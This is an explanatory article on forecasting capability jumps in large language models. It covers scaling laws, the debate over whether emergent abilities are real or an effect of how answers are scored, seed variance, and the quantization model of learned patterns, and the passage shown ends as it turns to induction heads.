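# Forecasting capability jumps from scaling and new kinds of training data

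## What is being forecast, and why is a falling loss not enough?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers improve on the previous model mostly by using a bigger network, more training text and more computing power. They can predict fairly closely how much better the bigger model will be at guessing the next word of a document. It is much harder for them to predict whether it will add long numbers correctly, repair a broken program or help someone break into a computer system. Forecasting capability jumps means trying to predict changes in abilities like these before the model exists. A capability here is something a model can do that a person can test, and a capability jump is a much larger rise in a capability than the earlier trend led people to expect.

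### How training works

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In training, an algorithm feeds the model a passage, checks how much probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that probability slightly higher. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in the rules of grammar or the fact that apples grow on trees. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

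Training reduces the loss, which measures how well the model predicts text. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the overall loss is the average over a large body of text. A token's loss is 0 if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. In the formulas below, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is roughly 6 × N × D.

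Next-token training produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, where the model tries tasks and an algorithm rewards success. Researchers measure what the model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They call these downstream tasks to distinguish them from the loss the model was trained to reduce.

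### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as model size, data and compute grew. If a developer divides compute (C) well between model size and data, the loss is proportional to C^-0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 3.0 becomes 2.67, and a further tenfold increase brings it to 2.38. These gains are small relative to the cost of the extra compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates the result as a gain of only a few percent from each doubling of model size or data.

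A curve of that form heads towards zero, and the loss cannot follow it there, because text is not fully predictable even for a perfect reader. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends had to level off somewhere. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, N, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text, D. A fit to more than 400 training runs gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

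The new fit also changed the advice on how to spend extra compute. By the 2020 figures, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and tokens should grow by about the same factor. To check this, they trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Their formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of roughly 3%.

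On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher, but the change varied widely by subject. Accuracy rose from 77.7% to 90.9% on international law and from 67.2% to 86.3% on human sexuality, while it fell from 37% to 32% on college mathematics and from 43% to 38.6% on econometrics. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the test for each subject is short. Still, nobody could have predicted from the two losses alone, 1.99 and 1.94, which subjects' scores would rise or fall.

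Even the loss is harder to predict than the Chinchilla formula suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on larger runs than those used to fit it, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Researchers have also disputed the fitted values, as an appendix to *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) notes, though the law is still widely used. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law, which makes it hard to say where the law will stop holding. The formula also has no term for post-training. A forecaster who predicted the loss exactly would still have to do most of the work of forecasting capabilities.

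### Two things the loss leaves open

The loss is an average over everything in the text, including punctuation, surnames, recipes and computer code. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that any one task contributes very little to this average, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss changes smoothly. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a model goes from guessing blindly among a thousand possible answers to getting every sum right. Its loss on those tokens drops from 6.9 to 0, but its overall loss drops by only 0.000007, too little to notice on a chart. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvement "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compared it with economic growth, which doesn't show the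 particular inventions behind it.

A forecaster who starts from the loss therefore doesn't know which new patterns the network will learn, or what it will be able to do by combining them. A pattern here is a piece of knowledge or a small algorithm that the network acquires in training, such as the spelling of a word or the procedure for carrying a digit. Using several patterns together is called composition. A network might learn every part of a task and still fail to combine them, or it might learn one last missing part and suddenly be able to do the whole task.

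### The case of GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 shows both uncertainties. It had 175 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, and a very similar design. Its loss was no surprise, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) extended the earlier trend by two more orders of magnitude of compute and reported "only a slight (if any) departure" from it.

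In-context learning drew attention. A user writes a few solved examples of a task into the prompt and adds a new case, and the model continues in the same way without changing its parameters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) classifies prompts as zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot by the number of examples they contain.

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on made-up word puzzles that were unlikely to occur in its training text. In one, the model had to restore a word with stray symbols between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved about 8% of these with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. In another, the word was spelled backwards, and GPT-3 got fewer than 1% right however many examples it had. To a person, the second puzzle looks hardly more difficult than the first. No one could have told from the loss curve that GPT-3 would often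 solve the first but almost never the second.

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition and about 25% on four-digit addition. It scored only 21% on problems that combine two operations on single-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8). The model may have failed to combine skills it already had, but it could also have been weak at single-digit multiplication, which was not tested on its own. In the arithmetic tests, the model often failed to carry a 1, which suggests a faulty procedure rather than recall from a memorised table. A search of the training data also found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the test.

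Some researchers anticipated in-context learning. GPT-2 had shown a weak version of it, and Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to test their guess that the ability would grow with scale. It did, but they could not predict from the loss how large the gain would be or on which tasks. Participants in a workshop reported in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) still found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data.

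### Predictable in general, unpredictable in particular

Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, argued from cases like this that developers can predict how good a large model will be overall but not its specific capabilities. They compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a given day. Besides GPT-3's arithmetic, they cite Gopher, whose versions below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where blind guessing gives 25%, while the full model reached 60%. They also cite a family of Google models that write programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very little progress over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

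Three hand-picked examples show that such things happen, but not how often, and Brown and colleagues describe improvement on most of their tasks as relatively smooth. Ganguli and colleagues also give a counterexample. They had language models predict people's film ratings, and the error fell so steadily with model size that they could extrapolate that a model would need about 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised system. So a trend does sometimes carry over to a specific task, but it is hard to know beforehand which tasks those are.

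The second part of the thesis concerns models that already exist. A language model accepts any text as input, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone writes a prompt that uses it. Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this with a use they consider wrong, predicting whether people arrested in a Florida county would offend again. They gave language models short descriptions of the defendants. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial risk score built for the purpose. When the descriptions included race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The model was not built to predict crime, and without the experiment nobody would have known that it could, or how biased its predictions would be.

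New ways of prompting can have the same effect across many tasks. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer makes large models noticeably better at mathematics with no further training, and researchers discovered this only after training the models. Such late discoveries are one reason why, as CSET observes, a test can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. They also make forecasts harder to score, since the first measurement of a finished model may be too low.

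### Three meanings of "jump"

The word "jump" covers three different events, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most familiar kind of jump is a fast rise with scale, seen when comparing finished models of different sizes. GPT-3's three-digit addition is the standard example. Accuracy was under 1% for every version below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion, and 80% at 175 billion. Researchers call a capability emergent when larger or longer-trained models have it but smaller or earlier ones showed no sign of it. How steep the rise looks depends partly on which model sizes were trained. There was no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise could have been sudden or spread over the whole gap. The apparent steepness also depends on the scoring rule, and researchers dispute how much of the suddenness would remain under a different one.

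Performance can also rise quickly during a single training run, while the network's size stays the same. Ganguli and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, where they call it "grokking" and refer to networks trained on small algorithmic tasks. A chart of different models' final scores cannot show such a rise because it has only one point per model.

A jump can also mean a result that beats the forecast. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models. This kind of jump depends on the forecaster as much as on the model. Even slow, steady progress will beat the forecast of someone who expected none, while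 someone who correctly extrapolated a very steep curve won't be surprised. Forecasters can also improve. In a contest that CSET describes, researchers' 2021 forecasts badly underestimated what language models would score on certain tasks a year later, but the forecasts they made in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate.

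## Are sudden jumps real, or produced by the way they are measured?

Much of the evidence for sudden jumps with scale comes from charts of models' test scores that several companies published separately. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected these charts in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and listed more than twenty examples of emergent abilities, which they define as abilities absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. When test scores for such an ability are plotted against training compute, they stay close to random guessing up to a certain scale and then rise well above chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the scores of the smaller models.

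One of Wei and colleagues' curves shows scores on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, a task from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. GPT-3's score began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. The score of LaMDA, a Google model family, didn't do so until about 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters. So the scale at which arithmetic improves sharply isn't fixed, and Wei and colleagues expect that better training data could lower it.

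Another curve shows results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of network of similar size. Google then trained PaLM without making that change. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, used about five times the compute of the largest earlier models on the chart, and scored above chance. A forecaster who had extended the flat line or trusted Brown and colleagues' explanation would not have predicted this result.

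Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring might help explain the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores were near chance. They thought scoring could be only part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on tests like Word in Context, where the model picks from given options and can't lose credit for a nearly correct answer.

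### How an all-or-nothing score makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this doubt into a theory with testable predictions. Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

loss per token = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative

The probability of the right token is then p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly. Suppose the correct answer is k tokens long and the researcher scores by exact match, giving a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the score is about p^k.

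For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers with all ten tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The chance per token rises by 19 percentage points from top to bottom, and the exact-match score rises by 79. Small tests make jumps look sharper. A model that gets each token right half the time would produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand tries, so on a test of 100 questions it would most likely score zero, and the researcher would report that it lacks the ability.

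Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede. A model that can solve a problem tends to get the whole answer right, which would put the true exact-match score above p^k. The formula is accurate enough to explain the shape of the curve but not to make precise predictions.

To test the theory, they had four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the scores on longer answers seemed to jump. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer, the improvement became gradual. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. The exact-match score also fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as the formula predicts.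 This is good evidence about arithmetic, but they tested no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it is unclear how steep the rise is in that range.

Most of the other models with reported jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed published BIG-Bench scores. They reasoned that jumps caused by the models should appear under every sensible scoring rule. They rated each curve by dividing its total rise by its typical step, which gives a high rating to a curve with one large step and many tiny ones. At most 5 of the 39 scoring rules showed possible jumps. Two rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list that Wei had labelled by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. The 92% is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use these two rules,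 because the rules could then account for most cases without being more likely than others to show jumps. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 rules and about ten model families to search, some sharp curves are also likely to turn up by chance.

In their last test, they created jumps on purpose. Nobody had reported sudden abilities in image models, so they trained small networks to compress pictures and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild pictures all at once.

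Schaeffer told HAI, Stanford's AI institute, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". He and his coauthors are more careful in the paper. They say that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, and state that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. They also accept that the best scoring rule depends on what people care about, which may itself have a threshold.

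### When every step has to be right

That last concession matters a great deal for forecasting. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares a model to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily, but her chance of clearing the hurdle goes from near zero to near certainty within a short period. Someone who measures height will see no sudden change in her ability, but someone who wants to predict whether she will clear the hurdle needs to look at that chance, which rises sharply.

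Barak accepts that many sharp curves disappear under a different score, but he doesn't think that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a series of steps, and one mistake can ruin everything after it. Partial credit for a program that doesn't run or a proof with a false step may help researchers study progress, but it is little use to someone who needs the program or the proof.

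A forecaster who knows the steps in a task could measure each one in small models, extend those smooth curves and multiply the results. But Barak argues that we often don't know how to break a task into steps, especially before anyone or anything has solved it. For example, a forecaster might correctly predict that the next model will get 99% of steps right, but believe that a job takes 20 steps when it really takes 100. She would predict a success rate of 82%, and the actual rate would be 37%. If one of the steps is of a kind she never tested, she has no basis for predicting a rate.

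Schaeffer and colleagues' theory works best in cases like addition, where anyone can write down the right answer and count its digits. For a task that no model can yet do, a smooth measure may exist, but researchers may find it only after a model succeeds. Barak concludes that even someone who can predict the next model's loss exactly may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

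### Thresholds that survive a change of score

Barak's argument doesn't depend on a jump in the underlying quantities, but some experiments suggest one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted scores against the loss instead of model size. Size had become a poor predictor of scores, since Meta's LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters and less compute.

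In one study, researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They tested these copies on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, and 28 smaller models trained for various lengths of time followed the same pattern.

On eight of the task sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on these four.

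Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the two exams with two continuous scores. The first, the probability that the model gave to the right option, began to rise at the same threshold. The second was the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement did not reflect knowledge. On a test with four options, a model that always answers A with full confidence is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75, half as much. Neither model knows anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge.

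They applied the same reasoning to the published LaMDA results. On their reading, only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, so the jump would reappear. This part is less certain because they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the Brier score. Tracking only the probability of the correct answer's text can also mislead. That probability can rise because the model has become better at writing plausible answers in general, which makes the wrong options more probable too.

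These results show that switching to a continuous score does not always produce a smooth curve from the beginning, but they are too narrow to establish that emergence is real. Du and colleagues tried continuous scores only on the two exams. GSM8K gives credit only for a correct final answer, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the threshold there. Scores also climb gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. The value of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer.

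A known threshold would be very useful to a forecaster. With the amount of data fixed, Du and colleagues write the loss as a floor plus (N₀/N)^a, where N₀ and a are fitted constants. The ability should then appear at

N = N₀ × (threshold − floor)^(−1/a)

A small error in the threshold causes a larger error in the predicted model size. For example, if a is 0.34, as in the Chinchilla formula, and the forecaster puts the threshold 0.50 above the floor when it is really 0.45 above, the model will have to be about 36% larger than she predicted. A bigger problem is that nobody knew the threshold was 2.2 until some models had passed it. Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that larger models will encounter further thresholds.

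### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Nearly all of these charts show one model at each size. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Developers of large models can rarely afford to repeat a run with another seed, so they don't know whether they would get the same abilities again.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose more gradually. Successful runs appeared quite abruptly once a network had three layers,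 but failure was still the most common result at that size.

A smooth change can therefore produce a jump that isn't caused by the scoring method. Each point on an ordinary scaling chart is one draw from such a population. The chart shows a sudden new ability if the draw at one size comes from the low group and the next from the high group, and a gentle slope if both come from the same group. Zhao and colleagues could find seeds that produced either pattern with the same data and settings.

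They also checked whether exact match had created the two groups. For each sum, they measured the loss on the worst token of the answer, which is a continuous measure, and they still found the two groups after averaging it over the test.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so they approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter version with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on news articles mixed with MMLU-style exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero while others scored 25% or more, and above 20%, every run scored at about the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version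 reached that level consistently when exam questions made up only 10% of the mixture. The loss on the exam also split the runs into groups, and a statistical test put the probability of such a split arising by chance below one in a thousand. The loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump across runs, so it could not be used to tell which runs had succeeded.

The jump in this experiment is modest. A score of zero means the model failed to reply with a valid option, and random guessing would score 25%. In the successful runs, the model had mainly learned how to answer a multiple-choice question. Learning to do this may also partly explain the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found.

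A third experiment concerned English grammar. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network could instead learn to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, producing "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Zhao and colleagues trained networks on examples that fitted both rules, along with other sentences that favoured one rule or the other. When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, networks with three layers scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. The extra capacity of six layers made networks more consistent, and most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

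If large models behave the same way, a forecast of the average score can be badly misleading. If half the runs would score 80% and half would score zero, the average is 40%, but no model would score close to that. A better forecast would give the probability that a run succeeds and its likely score if it does. It is unknown whether this matters for the largest models. The evidence comes from small networks and from partly erased models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and some of the experiments suggest that failure becomes rarer as models get larger.

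### More than a sharp curve

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think the debate so far has been wrong to focus on the shape of a curve. They note that most of the roughly 100 papers reviewed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with the sudden appearance of an ability. Scientists who study complex systems instead use the word for a higher level of organisation that allows a shorter description of a system while still predicting what it will do. For example, an engineer can predict how a fluid will flow from pressure and a few other bulk quantities, without considering its molecules.

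By this standard a sharp curve isn't necessary, because a new organisation can form gradually. Nor is it sufficient. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop, and then work perfectly, without any reorganisation of the whole. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- a new organisation appears as the system grows;
- the system changes rapidly into a state that needs a new description;
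- it uses compressed internal representations;
- it discovers new basic elements with which to encode regularities;
- what it learns on one task helps it with others.

Researchers cannot establish most of these criteria from test scores alone, so they have to look inside the network. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider this evidence suggestive but incomplete, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves. In their view, no claim of an emergent capability in a language model has yet met the full standard.

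For forecasting, it matters in practice whether a network has learned a method that works beyond its training examples. Zhao and colleagues trained single-layer networks to count, and these networks did so almost perfectly up to the lengths used in training. All of them failed on longer sequences, however wide they were, but deeper networks could succeed on both the training lengths and longer ones. A test limited to the training lengths would have rated the two kinds as equal, although only the deeper networks had learned a procedure they could extend.

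### What this leaves for the forecaster

A score near zero is weak evidence that the next model will also fail. Before relying on it, a forecaster should use a larger test and compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers with what guessing would give. Where the steps of a task are known, this can reveal progress that an all-or-nothing score hides. Schaeffer and colleagues started from the worry that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. There will be warning of some abilities, if someone has thought of them and measured the right thing in smaller models.

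Even then, it is easier to see progress than to predict when a jump will come. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six tasks improved before the scores did, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested in 2026. Better tests can resolve the part of the disagreement that is about how to score answers. The part about what happens inside the network is harder to resolve, because even a smooth curve may be the combined effect of many patterns that the network learned abruptly, one after another.

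## Which new patterns will a larger model learn, and when?

If a smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt changes, a forecaster needs to know what those changes are and in which order they come. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory of that order in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network's knowledge is made up of learned patterns, called quanta, each of which the network either has completely or doesn't have at all. A quantum can be a fact, a small algorithm or some other basic skill.

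### A queue of patterns

The theory rests on three assumptions:

- A network's performance depends only on which patterns it has learned.
- Some patterns reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network therefore has all the patterns of a smaller one, plus some more.
- The frequencies with which the patterns are useful follow a power law.

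Give the most frequently used pattern the number 1, the next one the number 2, and so on. Pattern number k then helps to predict a share of tokens proportional to

k^−(a+1)

where a is a positive constant. Suppose also that every pattern lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. A network with the first n patterns still misses that saving on every token that needs a later pattern. Its loss above the floor is therefore proportional to the combined frequency of patterns n + 1, n + 2 and all the rest. Adding up the tail of a power law lowers the exponent by one, which gives

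loss − floor ∝ n^−a

Michaud and colleagues assume that every pattern takes up the same number of parameters, so a network with ten times the parameters holds ten times as many patterns. Loss above the floor then falls with parameter count N as N^−a, the same form as the size term in the Chinchilla formula. The exponent was about 0.083 for the language models they measured, so ten times the parameters would cut this loss by only 17%, even though nine out of ten patterns in the larger network would be new. Most of the new patterns would help so rarely that together they would lower the average loss only slightly.

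The same reasoning applies to training text, if a network has to come across a pattern a certain number of times before it learns it:

tokens needed = occurrences needed / frequency

If a pattern helps with one token in a billion and a network needs 1,000 occurrences to learn it, the network will learn it after about a trillion tokens. Gopher's 300 billion training tokens would have contained about 300 occurrences, too few for it to learn the pattern. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion would have contained about 1,400, which is enough. The frequency and the threshold are invented, but Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could make real predictions this way by estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. Any error in these inputs changes the forecast proportionally. If the pattern is three times rarer than the forecaster thought and also needs three times as many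 occurrences, the network will learn it after about nine trillion tokens.

The theory also links two exponents that researchers can measure separately. If the loss above the floor falls as N^(−a) with model size N, it should fall as D^(−a/(a+1)) with the amount of text D. The Chinchilla fit gave an exponent of 0.34 for size, which implies 0.25 for text. The fit gave 0.28 for text, which is fairly close given that researchers dispute the fitted values. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is too simple in treating size and text as separate limits on the number of patterns, because larger networks learn more from the same text.

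### From toy data to real language

To test the theory, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of separate patterns with known frequencies. They trained networks to read strings of ones and zeros and report whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even, a problem called sparse parity. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three positions out of 100, which the network had to discover. A label at the start of each string showed which version applied. The most common version occurred about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

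The networks ranged in width from 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. On any one version of the task, the networks failed below a certain scale and succeeded above it, and they learned the versions roughly from most to least frequent. The average loss over all the versions followed a smooth power law. The order of learning was less regular across network sizes than across amounts of data, possibly because the random starting parameters influenced which versions a network learned.

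Many small jumps can therefore add up to a scaling law. But Michaud and colleagues had built the data to fit the theory, and language may be different. So they turned to Pythia, a family of openly available language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens each. They took seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and recorded each model's loss on each of about 10 million tokens. The average loss followed a power law for the six smallest models, but the largest didn't fit it.

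On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts, but on most it improved at several sizes, often gradually. Michaud and colleagues argue that predicting one token can depend on many patterns. To continue a physics lecture, for example, a model might use grammar, the topic and the equation in the previous line, and learning to use each of these could lower the loss a little at a different scale. Borrowing from genetics, they call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one pattern and polygenic if it depends on many.

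In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on toy tasks that each need two parities, one private to the task and one shared with other tasks. On one task, the loss dropped to a plateau when the network learned the private parity and dropped again when it learned the shared one. With dozens of such steps instead of two, the loss curve would look smooth.

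This reply makes the theory very hard to refute. A sharp curve counts as one pattern and a smooth curve as many, so almost any curve will fit. Michaud and colleagues admit that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. Even the sharp curves are weak evidence, because there was only one training run at each size, and a sudden drop in loss on a single token may be noise.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the patterns inside a language model. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. A token's gradient is the direction in which training would shift the parameters to predict that token better. If two tokens have similar gradients, the network probably uses the same parts to predict both. Many of the groups made sense. One contained tokens that continued a numbered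 sequence, whatever the numbers were.

Group sizes should follow the theory's power law. With a = 0.083, a chart of group size against rank on logarithmic scales should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they count this as rough agreement. The agreement is very rough, because the same margin also includes −1.34, the slope given by the exponent of 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted after subtracting a floor from the loss.

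### Prerequisites and hard patterns

Even if learning comes in discrete pieces, frequency alone may not decide their order. Minniti and colleagues give the example of a network that has to compute x^8, which is difficult to learn directly. A network that has already learned to square a number can compute it by squaring three times, so squaring is likely to come first, even if every example in the data calls for x^8.

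They therefore rank patterns by two quantities. Demand is the share of examples that need the pattern, and conditional complexity is the difficulty of learning it given what the network has already learned. The time to learn a pattern is then roughly

time ∝ conditional complexity / demand

A pattern that is ten times as common as another but a hundred times as hard will take ten times as long to learn. Difficulty also changes during training, because learning one pattern can make others easier to learn.

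When Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 unrelated parity tasks of equal difficulty, it learned the common ones earlier, as Michaud and colleagues' theory would suggest, with a correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. They then built pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task combined the answer to its "parent" with one further parity. The networks learned the parents first when the child tasks occurred 1.1 times as often as the parents. When the same child tasks occurred five times as often as the parents, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently by a route that bypassed the parent. A forecaster who knew every pattern in this data, and which ones build on which, would therefore still have needed the exact mixture to predict the order. The experiment is small, with three random seeds per mixture, and nobody has measured how often language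 models take such routes.

Models can also learn common patterns late because the patterns are hard. Sparse parity shows this most clearly when there is only one version of the task, so that every training example calls for the same pattern. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of networks on this problem and found that the time to learn it rose steeply with the number of relevant positions. In a string of 30 bits, there are 435 possible pairs of positions and 27,405 possible sets of four. Finding three of the four doesn't improve a network's predictions, because the parity of those three is right only half the time. Language may contain patterns like this. Judging whether an argument is valid would help to predict a great deal of text, but it might be so hard to learn that only very large models manage it, and in that case a forecast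 based on frequency alone would expect it far too early.

The biggest practical obstacle is that nobody has a list of the patterns that today's models haven't learned, or knows how often each one occurs. Michaud and colleagues' sorting method cannot supply one, because it starts from tokens that a model already predicts well. For a few simple skills, such as doing written sums, a researcher could search the training text and count the examples. But it is unclear how anyone would count the places where a skill like planning a cyberattack would have helped to predict the next word. Minniti and colleagues guess that language has a fairly small stock of general patterns, such as recognising a noun phrase, and a rapidly growing number of specialised ones that build on them, such as finding an off-by-one error in a program's loop. If so, most of the new patterns a larger model learns will be specialised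 and rare, and a list of them would be extremely long.

### A pattern that researchers watched arrive

Even without such a list, a forecaster can watch a model during training for signs of what it is about to learn. The best-studied example is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 models at many points during training to see when induction heads appear and what they do.

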